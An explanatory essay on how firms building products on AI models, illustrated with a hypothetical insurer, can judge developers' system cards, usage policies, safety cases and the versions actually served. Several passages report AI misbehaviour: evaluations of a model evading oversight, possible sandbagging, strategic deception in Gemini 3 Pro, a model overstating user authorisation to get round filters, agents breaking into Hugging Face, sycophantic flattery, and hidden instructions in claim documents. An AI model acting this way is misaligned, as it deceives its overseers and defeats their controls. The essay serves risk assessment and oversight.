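# How firms that build on AI models should treat developers' safety assurances

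## What deployers are told about a model and what they cannot check

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train large AI models and sell access to them over the internet. Banks, hospitals, insurers and software firms build products on those models without holding a copy. Before releasing a model, the company that trained it (the developer) runs evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. It then publishes a safety assurance, a statement that the model is acceptably safe, with some of the evidence. The firm that builds on the model (the deployer) can read the assurance but can seldom repeat the tests behind it, so it has to decide how much to trust the assurance.

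A hypothetical insurer wants an assistant that reads a claim file (the claimant's account, the repair estimate and the policy wording), summarises it for a claims handler and suggests whether the policy covers the loss. This plan is ordinary. *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that CLARA Analytics already sells what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims. Insurers also buy general-purpose models directly, according to *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with* (Sellers, 2026). In autumn 2026, the hypothetical insurer has shortlisted two of these models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and is leaning towards the first.

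### What the insurer receives

The longest document is the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its evaluations and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Much of it concerns whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and one chapter assesses the model's welfare. Some findings still matter to an insurer whose assistant will write about people's claims. On factual questions answered from memory, the model abstains less often than an earlier one, Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Under pressure from its instructions, it asserts falsehoods more often than other recent Claude models, at least where little harm seems likely. But no heading in the card's table of contents mentions insurance, and the nearest tests are of office work and legal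 tasks.

The next document is the usage policy, which sets conditions of use, meaning the setting and safeguards that a safety claim assumes. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists "determining the outcome of a claim" among its high-risk uses. A qualified person with authority to change the assistant's recommendation must review it before the insurer acts on it, and the insurer must tell the claimant that AI played a part. The rule does not cover internal summarising. Paying a claim in full is exempt at least from prior human review, but paying a reduced amount is not. These conditions exist to protect the claimant, and the high-risk rules do not protect the insurer from the loss if the assistant wrongly recommends full payment.

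The conditions also change. In a 2025 update, Anthropic explained that the high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, which an insurer could have read as exempting a tool for its own handlers. The present wording covers anyone who uses the model to make such a recommendation. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, lists the effective date of that wording as 12 November 2026, which is after the hypothetical insurer chooses the model but before it launches the product.

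Anthropic offers business customers SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor examines a service company's controls over data, and certification to ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. It also holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which it says covers its "AI management system". These are evidence about how the developer runs its business. An auditor can find every control in order even if the company's model misreads exclusion clauses, so a purchasing department may be mistaken if it treats the certificates as evidence that the model is safe.

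Finally, the contract states explicitly what the customer must check. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer is responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit its use, including where human review is appropriate. The service comes "as is", and the customer may not reverse engineer it. (How far such terms limit the developer's liability is a question of contract law, discussed later.) So the insurer holds a long report suggesting that the model is acceptably safe and a contract under which the developer does not promise that it is fit for any particular purpose. The two are consistent, since the report concerns the model's safety and the contract concerns who is responsible for its use, but a firm that reads only the report will misjudge its position.

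### What it lacks, and why

The insurer never receives the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, and it learns little about the training data. Anthropic's card describes its data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the subject in a sentence about "diverse datasets". The insurer cannot use the version without safeguards on which Anthropic ran some of its most important tests. It gets test scores but seldom the questions. OpenAI, for example, built its main safety benchmarks from difficult conversations with real users, which it could hardly share with customers.

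Deployers also cannot see a developer's internal incident records, so they depend on the developer to find and disclose its own lapses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported one such lapse. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document in which Anthropic disclosed the lapse, reported that it lasted eleven months without the company noticing. Asking the developer does not always help, even for a member of the US Congress. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including whether the three incidents it had found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones.

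Why can't the insurer simply repeat the evaluations? There are three separate obstacles, and they call for different remedies.

One obstacle is limited access. Without the weights or an unguarded version of the model, a tester can only send requests to the public service, and the responses may not be the model's own. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes testers who had this problem with an earlier release. Filters screened each prompt, and the service either refused flagged prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic required every user to let it retain prompts for 30 days. A developer could remove much of this obstacle by agreement with a customer.

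Cost and lack of skill would still be obstacles. For one exercise in Anthropic's biology testing, five biologists with doctorates worked alongside specialists in language models for 16 hours, and independent experts then graded the plans. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare Astra's conduct with its predecessor's. An insurer could perhaps afford something similar, but it would probably do it badly, and a badly run test tends to reassure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long superseded, exploited only 5% of software flaws of one type in its first tests, a result that reflected the testers as much as the model. Other testers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at a single attempt and all of them with repeated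 attempts.

The remaining obstacle is secrecy, and some of it is justified. A full account of a test of whether a model can help make a virus would give some help to anyone trying to make one. In a pilot report on the risks of its own models, Anthropic (2025) gave two grounds for removing text from the public version: that the text would increase the risk of misuse, and that its commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. A deployer has good reason to accept the first ground, but the second rests on the developer's view of its own interests. Deployers often cannot tell which ground applies to a given redaction. For example, the contents list of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 includes an appendix whose title is blacked out.

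A developer can share information with outside reviewers that it withholds from the public. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew on material that ordinary customers don't get: a draft internal review, Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report.

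### Claims the insurer can test

So far this looks bleak for the insurer, but the obstacles do not bear equally on everything a developer claims.

Anthropic judges that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misuse evaluation works only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, which may require versions of the model that attackers cannot get. Even then, they say, drawing out an ability proves that the model has it, while failing to do so is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The insurer has neither the expertise nor the special access, so it can hardly test Anthropic's judgment, but its decision about claims handling does not depend on the answer.

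The insurer can check for itself how the assistant behaves in its own product. It can test whether the assistant invents policy terms, treats two identical claims differently when the names differ, or obeys an instruction that a claimant has hidden in a repair estimate. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks of this last kind in its internal tests, up from 96.23%. That is a large improvement, but roughly two attacks in a thousand still succeeded. The insurer can plant such instructions in its own documents and count how often the assistant obeys them. It can also run the assistant on old claims whose correct outcome its handlers know. Testing a model on the deployer's own data and in its own setting is called local validation. The insurer is better equipped to do this than the developer, which has never seen the insurer's claims.

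A deployer also cannot use the developer's figures to estimate how often the model will fail in its own product. OpenAI warns that it built its safety benchmarks around hard cases, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It also ran them without the filters used when the model is in service. In a revision six days after publication, it added that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

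Another reason to test the assembled product is that faults can arise from the combination of parts, while each firm in the chain generally sees only the parts it manages. Neumann and Singh give an example in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. They imagine an employee who tells a company's support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and a passing complaint becomes a formal report, even though every component did roughly what its maker intended. Tests of the model alone would miss this fault, and tests of the finished product might show the bad outcome but not its cause.

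### What a passed test is worth

Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a serious fault in this setting, such as a tendency to read one common exclusion as granting coverage. Suppose also that a test catches 80% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models in the same position, 100 would have the fault, and the test would catch 80 of them. The other 20 would pass, along with the 900 sound models, so a model that passes would still have a 20 in 920 chance, or about 2.2%, of having the fault.

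If the test catches only 30% of such faults, 70 faulty models pass along with the 900 sound ones. A model that passes then has about a 7.2% chance of being faulty, down from 10% before the test, so the insurer has learned very little. In general, if the chance of a fault before the test is p and the test catches a share s of faults, the chance after a pass is p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

The numbers are invented, but the same point holds with other numbers. A pass is strong evidence only if the test is likely to catch the fault in question, and that likelihood depends on the setting. A developer's test might catch 80% of the faults that matter to a software company and 30% of those that matter to an insurer, yet both firms would see the same score. This is the best argument for deployers to run their own tests as well. If the developer's test catches 30% of the faults that matter to the insurer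 and the insurer's own test independently catches 80%, two passes reduce the chance of such a fault to about 1.5%. If both tests miss the same faults, the second pass may add no evidence.

Failures that happen only occasionally need a different calculation. Suppose the insurer runs the assistant on 3,000 closed claims and finds no serious errors. It can then be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 in a million uses. This bound comes from what statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is 5% when r is about 3/n.

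Even this holds only if the insurer drew the trials at random from claims like those the assistant will handle. Three thousand simple windscreen claims would not show how it handles flood claims. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million, the insurer would need three million trials without a failure, more than it could plausibly check. So it launches the assistant with a handler reviewing every recommendation to refuse or reduce a claim, as the usage policy requires anyway. It also reviews a sample of full payments for its own protection.

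### When relying on the developer is reasonable

It can still be reasonable to rely on other people's tests. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) note in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains let firms outsource technology, data and expertise that would otherwise be too expensive. The same is true of safety testing. A developer can run an expensive evaluation once for thousands of customers, with specialists few of them could hire and versions of the model none of them can use.

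The scale of the evidence also matters. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. At a rate of 0.01%, the insurer's 3,000 trials would have about a three in four chance of missing the behaviour entirely. The developer's evidence on such rare conduct is better than anything the insurer could gather, and ignoring it for the sake of independence would be a mistake.

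A firm relies mechanically when it acts on an outside judgement without making its own assessment. Mechanical and reasonable reliance can look identical at launch, but the difference shows when the judgement changes. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. An insurer relying mechanically would continue if its procedure required a rating of "low" and stop if it required "very low". An insurer relying reasonably would ask whether the incidents bear on a claims assistant. They might if the assistant can send payments or open outside systems, but are much less likely to if it only drafts summaries. To ask that question, the insurer must already know which of the developer's claims it depends on and why the developer was in a position to know.

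Credit ratings are the precedent here because investors relied on them mechanically and on a vast scale, even though they could not easily reproduce the ratings and the issuers being rated had paid for them. Regulators had written the ratings into financial rules and later tried to remove them, so there is a record of both the failure and the attempted remedies.

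## A Google DeepMind safety case applied to a customer's use

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a list of test results, it shows which conclusions depend on which tests. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model Google has since superseded. In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined the argument from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In August, a team that included two of the reviewers tried to use the safety case as a customer would, but couldn't.

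### Why DeepMind thought the model could not scheme

The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini would lack the ability to cause severe harm even if its aims were bad. It did not try to prove that Gemini's aims were good, which would have been harder.

The argument has two premises. The first is that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming. Stealth here means the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness means the ability to discover and use relevant facts about the setting the model is running in. The second premise is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have caused severe harm by scheming.

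DeepMind based its claim that a model would need so much stealth on an analogy with employees. Companies already supervise their staff, and it held that this supervision has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their employers. A model under comparable supervision would therefore have to be as stealthy as those people. This step depends on the company using the model as much as on the model itself, which matters a great deal to anyone outside Google.

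DeepMind supported the claim about Gemini's abilities with five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of each. In the stealth test, the model plays a customer support agent that can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To score highly, the model must work out when it can break the rules without being caught. In the test of situational awareness, a setting limits how much text the model can write at once, and the model can finish its task only if it notices the limit and changes the setting.

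Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at the tests that most directly required concealment, such as covering its tracks. But in a stealth test of whether models could steer people towards bad decisions, they succeeded without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved three of the eleven situational-awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges when DeepMind ran the tests on it in November 2025. (The report gives the number of stealth tests as five in one place and four in another.) DeepMind concluded that the model remained below its threshold for concern.

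According to the same report, outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". DeepMind's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare situations when the model acts on its own, but they judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was too weak at stealth and situational awareness. That judgment may be sound for harm to society, but an insurer still has a problem if its assistant misleads a handler about a single claim.

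### What the reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers set out an argument as claims, reasoning steps and evidence, then look for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a step. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of developers who write their own safety cases. Each reviewer first read the case alone. The team then drew up its own list of routes to harm, weighed the test evidence and wrote three counter-arguments.

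The reviewers struggled in large part because they could not establish what DeepMind was claiming. The paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within the laboratory or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory it would have in practice, or whether Google had relied on the case when it decided to release Gemini.

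The reviewers then disputed the premise about stealth. DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and had described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found little evidence beyond the analogy with employees. They offered counterexamples, including the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 and the faulty trading software that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Both were accidents, and Knight's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold, so neither shows that a saboteur could cause severe harm with little stealth. But the CrowdStrike crash contradicts DeepMind's claim as worded, and both incidents show that one bad change can pass a company's ordinary checks and do great damage, which should worry a firm about to accept code from a model.

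The reviewers found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked the measured abilities on these tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests were variations on one problem, noticing that a settings file needed changing, so the eleven results gave much less evidence than eleven independent ones would have. The tests also ran mostly in single sessions, so they could miss awareness that a model builds up through memory. A model that recognised a test might also do badly on purpose, and DeepMind had taken no measures to rule this out.

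The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They also held it to the standard of a deployment decision, although DeepMind may have meant it as research. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, DeepMind called this line of work "nascent" and said the tests had no explicit criteria for accepting risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published the same month as the review, treats stealth and situational awareness more formally. If DeepMind cannot rule out that a model's abilities would let it significantly undermine human control, DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk. The framework requires a safety case only for models that reach its higher "critical" levels.

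### A robotics company tries to use the case

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider whether a fictional company, RobotCorp, could build on DeepMind's work. RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people, for example in car factories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software faster. The company already has a safety case for code written by people, so its safety team only has to deal with what the agent adds. RobotCorp must keep the risk of injury very low and losses from faulty code below $10 million.

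Four people played the roles of safety expert and decision-maker over 12 weeks. They first planned to use the agent throughout the company and to include DeepMind's case as a ready-made part of their own. They found objections to it that they could not answer, so they narrowed the plan to the product development team and wrote a new claim that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months would be less than 1 in 10,000. They defined unacceptable harm as a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty.

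The team assigned half of this allowance to harm involving human malice and split the rest equally between mistakes and scheming, which left 1 in 40,000 for scheming. It gave no derivation for the original target. By the rule of three, a company relying on trials alone would need about 120,000 three-month trials without a failure, or 30,000 years of operation, to be 95% confident of meeting the 1-in-40,000 limit.

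The team therefore turned to safeguards: checks on the agent's code before it enters the product, physical limits on the robots that no software can override, and a procedure for suspending the agent and withdrawing its code. They then looked for faults in their argument. They compared it with British government guidance on disloyal employees and found that they had overlooked ways an AI might influence staff or help an outsider. They also had no evidence yet that the safeguards would work. In the end they changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing the safeguards and gathering the evidence.

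DeepMind's case failed to transfer partly because it covered use inside Google, where DeepMind could make assumptions about oversight. Barrett and colleagues argue that the case was therefore an argument about control, though it was presented as one about the model's inability. "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment", they write. Suppose Google's reviewers would catch any sabotage by a moderately stealthy model, while RobotCorp has two busy engineers approving hundreds of changes a day. The same model, with the same test scores, could be harmless at Google and dangerous at RobotCorp.

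The safety case also addressed the wrong scale of harm for RobotCorp. The reviewers read DeepMind as ruling out losses above $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit, and a model that could never cause a billion-dollar loss might still cause a $50 million one. DeepMind never endorsed the $1 billion figure, but the objection doesn't depend on it. RobotCorp considers even one death unacceptable, whereas in another 2025 paper, which the reviewers quote, DeepMind described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and said that a self-driving car crash would not qualify.

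Finally, the safety case had unresolved objections. DeepMind had noted that an AI might act too fast for its overseers and that companies might relax oversight to save money, and the reviewers added others. A customer that adopts the argument faces all these objections, usually with less information than DeepMind has to answer them.

The exercise has limits as evidence. Nobody ran a coding agent in a real robotics company, and the participants designed, but did not carry out, tests of whether a decision-maker understood the case. Barrett and Bloomfield had both worked on the April review, so this was hardly an independent check of its conclusions. DeepMind had also not offered the case to customers. The exercise cannot show how often real firms misread safety cases or whether RobotCorp's safeguards would succeed. But the mismatch between DeepMind's claim and a customer's needs is clear from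 the documents alone.

### Component safety cases

Other industries have long used parts whose makers do not know exactly where the parts will be used. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, the supplier of a compliant part provides a safety manual. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a part without a particular vehicle in mind if it states its assumptions about use. The railway standard EN 50129 has similar "safety application conditions". Under all three, the buyer can rely on the supplier's claim only if its own system meets the conditions attached to that claim.

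Barrett and colleagues propose that AI developers supply a component safety case of this kind with each model. It would state the conditions of use under which the safety claim holds and what the customer must do to meet them. It would describe the known ways in which the model fails or comes under attack, with enough data on reliability for the customer to judge their importance. It would also include capability tests that customers can use in designing their own safeguards, tied to an identified version so that they know when the results have expired. (Knowing which version one is being served is a separate problem, taken up in the next section.)

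For the insurer choosing a claims assistant, such a document might state that the developer's safety claim assumes the assistant cannot send payments and that a handler reviews every refusal. It might also give the rate at which the assistant obeys instructions hidden in repair estimates, and name the version and settings tested. Some of this information exists separately in Anthropic's usage policy and OpenAI's system card. But the insurer has no document explaining which safety claim would fail, and how badly, if the insurer stopped reviewing refusals.

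The analogy with industrial parts is imperfect. A maker of brake controllers knows that they will go into vehicles, while a developer cannot list every use of a general-purpose model. A developer may also hesitate to state precise conditions if customers could later cite them in a dispute. Barrett and colleagues expect that claims of inability will soon be untenable for the most capable models. They point to the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also know of no safety case arguing that a model's aims are good enough to make it safe in any setting, so customers would still have to build and justify their own controls. These are reasons for a developer to promise less, but poor reasons for it to withhold known failures or leave customers to guess which version it tested.

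### Do system cards justify their conclusions?

Most deployers will receive a system card instead of a safety case, and critics say system cards often don't explain how their results support their conclusions. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an undated essay on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues that a reader should be able to follow the reasoning from measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader gets only "a summary of institutional judgement".

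More detail does not necessarily solve this. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, lists more than ten biological and chemical evaluations reported by Anthropic for Claude 4 Opus and none reported by DeepSeek for R1. But even ten results are hard to interpret unless the developer says which of them would have changed its mind.

Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro explains its conclusion about cybersecurity better than its conclusion about scheming. The model solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and passed the level at which Google takes a closer look. Google still concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level, because it completed none of 13 harder and more realistic simulated attacks. A reader can follow that reasoning and dispute it. For scheming, Google gave the scores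 and its conclusion but did not say what score would have changed that conclusion.

The 2026 documents only partly answer the criticism. In its April framework, Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It also allows itself to change an alert threshold that a model has reached if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. Anthropic's stated reason for raising its risk estimate and OpenAI's warning about an absence of observed failures are more helpful because they make the developers' judgements easier to understand. A deployer still has to take those judgements largely on trust.

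*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that developers should report test results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what could happen if the safeguards failed, and tests with them show whether they work. The paper demonstrates the difference on two models that are now old, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Both correctly answered 70–75% of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, so they would have looked equally risky on knowledge scores alone. But when the researchers rewrote the questions as harmful requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with under 15%.

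Practice has moved in this direction. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses the model's safety-related behaviour separately from its potentially dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also ran important tests of Fable 5.1 and Astra without some or all of their safeguards. Such results provide much of the worst-case information that Bowen and colleagues wanted. They are less helpful to an insurer that wants to know how the filtered product will behave, so the insurer should check whether a given score describes that product or the model with safeguards removed.

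Even a good report is of limited use if it arrives after the customer has built the product. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. Google published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August. The letter accused Google of breaking a promise it made at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model.

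The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. Google had called the March version a preview, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed report once per model family, after the models became generally available. The lawmakers wanted the obligation to begin when the public could first use a model. Their definition suits deployers better, because a firm can build a product on a preview, and any faults in the preview will still harm the firm's customers.

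Google was prompter with Gemini 3 Pro, publishing both a model card and the longer safety report in November 2025, the month it launched the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promised firms building on the model more information than earlier cards had given. Prompt publication isn't enough, though, because developers revise these documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) warns that cards may change as a model does.

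Some models may get no full report. In 2025 OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since other OpenAI models outperformed it on many benchmarks. That is a reasonable way to decide where to look for catastrophic risks, but businesses often choose a cheaper model because they do not need the most capable one, and a cheaper model can misread an insurance policy just as easily. Before signing, the insurer should ask which published evaluations cover the exact model it plans to buy, and treat a report on a more powerful related model as weak evidence.

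## The model that was tested and the model that is served

Even if a system card covers the exact model the insurer plans to buy, the developer ran the tests it reports before release, on one combination of weights, instructions and filters. The served model is the whole system that answers a deployer's requests, and a provider can change most of it without changing the name. The system that receives the insurer's claim files next spring may therefore differ from the one that was tested.

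### What lies behind a model name

A claim file may pass through several parts of the provider's system before the insurer sees an answer. A filter screens the request, and a routing rule chooses which model will handle it. The provider may add hidden instructions (a system prompt). A tokenizer cuts the text into the pieces the model reads, and the weights then produce an answer within the provider's limit on computing. Another filter may screen the answer. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that current regulation mostly concerns the weights, while many changes happen in the parts around them.

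The weights can change too, even when the model's name stays the same. DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases over nineteen months. A provider can also quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory and money.

OpenAI's *Changelog* records subtler changes. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by altering the software that runs it, without changing the weights. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a fault that had made both models worse at reading images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. An insurer that had spent those three days testing either model on photographs of dented cars would have had to start again. GPT-6 Astra, which is on the insurer's shortlist, comes with monitoring that can stop a conversation for review while the model is working as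 an agent. If OpenAI made that monitoring stricter, an assistant built on Astra might begin to stop halfway through a claim, even though the model had not changed.

It also matters who hosts the model. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so an insurer that tests on one and launches on the other has tested a different system from the one its customers will use.

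### What public documents let a customer trace

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports an audit of public documentation from seven developers and six hosts. The auditors looked for a chain of custody from a published safety evaluation to the system that customers use. This requires a versioned record of what the developer tested, an identifier in the service showing which version is answering, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or narrows earlier safety claims. None of the 13 providers' documentation met the full standard.

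This finding covers only what providers publish. They may keep exact internal records and may tell a large customer more under contract. But a deployer with only the public documents can't confirm that a score in a system card applies to the system it is paying for.

The auditors also ran four small probes. The first examined replies that steer a user away from a harmful request without openly refusing it. A test that only counts refusals could misclassify these replies. The second compared services offering DeepSeek V3, the third compared languages within a single deployment, and the fourth repeated prompts over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the service, the language and the date.

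The probes can't show why two services differ. The cause might be numerical precision, hidden instructions or a filter, and an outsider sees only the answers. Four limited probes also can't show how common such differences are. A model can behave differently in Polish and English without having been changed, so the language result isn't evidence of a change. Given that result, an insurer with Polish-speaking claimants should still test in Polish.

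Abraham and Bucknall scored an overlapping sample of nine developers and seven hosts and found much the same gap. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that it had tested and that customers could call, and none gave customers a way to confirm that the system answering them was the one tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for example, discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers call dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not link the two. Anthropic's link is partial, because although its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that it evaluated the final released version, some of the scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so individual scores may be arguable.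 The finding that none offered a means of confirmation is harder to dispute, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

### Testing from outside which model is answering

A suspicious customer might try to identify the model from its answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works when a provider advertises one model but secretly serves a cheaper one, such as a quantised copy, and the tester has a genuine copy for comparison. They set up the substitutions themselves, so their results do not show that any developer cheats.

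Asking the model to identify itself was nearly useless. The answers usually gave the right model family, but those about size or precision were correct less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could make one model's answers name another model. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style had told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time in earlier research, but they scored about 50%, the same as guessing, when they had to separate an original from its quantised copy.

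Standard benchmarks also failed to reveal the swap. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and the quantised version 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the quantised version scored higher. The swap might still matter to an insurer, because Cai and colleagues warn that quantisation might also affect safety or introduce bias, which these benchmarks do not measure.

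A more sophisticated method compares the statistical pattern of many answers with the pattern from the genuine model. When all the answers came from the quantised copy, the test sometimes detected the substitution for larger models but rarely for smaller ones. When only 20% did, it flagged the provider about 5% of the time, which is as often as it would flag an honest one. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

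Even an honest provider's outputs can differ from those of the model that was tested. Cai and colleagues set two models to choose the most likely word at every step, which should remove randomness. They then compared several providers' answers to 100 questions with answers from their own copies of the models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A customer that treated every mismatch as a substitution would therefore accuse every provider, including the honest ones.

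Log probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each piece of text is, gave a much stronger signal. But the tester needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison, and no customer has a copy of Claude or GPT-6. OpenAI also does not supply log probabilities for GPT-6 Astra.

With hardware attestation, the provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor, and the hardware produces proof of which software and weights were loaded there. If the developer published a fingerprint of the version it tested, a customer could check directly that the served version matched, which the public documents do not allow. In a trial with a small model on one processor, running the model this way cut total output by about 3% when 64 requests ran at once and by 15% for a single request. Adoption is the harder problem, because providers would have to offer the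 service and let outsiders verify the software, and customers would have to trust the chip maker. Attestation would not show that the tested model was safe, and it would not cover any filter or routing rule that ran outside the sealed area.

### Unofficial resellers

The evidence of substitution is stronger for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and audited three. Of the 24 model endpoints tested, 11 failed a check against the claimed model's fingerprint and another three deviated substantially from it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly on a medical benchmark through Google's own service, but about 37% through each of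 the three resellers.

A failed fingerprint test gives reason to suspect that another model was substituted, but it doesn't prove this or show what the operator intended. Zhang and colleagues don't extend their results to the other 14 services. They excluded Azure and other documented channels from the study, so its failure rates are not evidence about a developer's own service or an authorised cloud host.

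Our insurer is unlikely to buy from an anonymous reseller, but a small software supplier might, and the insurer could then buy that supplier's product. The insurer should ask its suppliers which route their requests take and whose account pays for them. Testing may also help, because a genuine service exists for comparison. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test that compares a reseller's answers with a fingerprint from a reference service to estimate the share of requests sent to another model.

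### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a change that went wrong on a developer's own service. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

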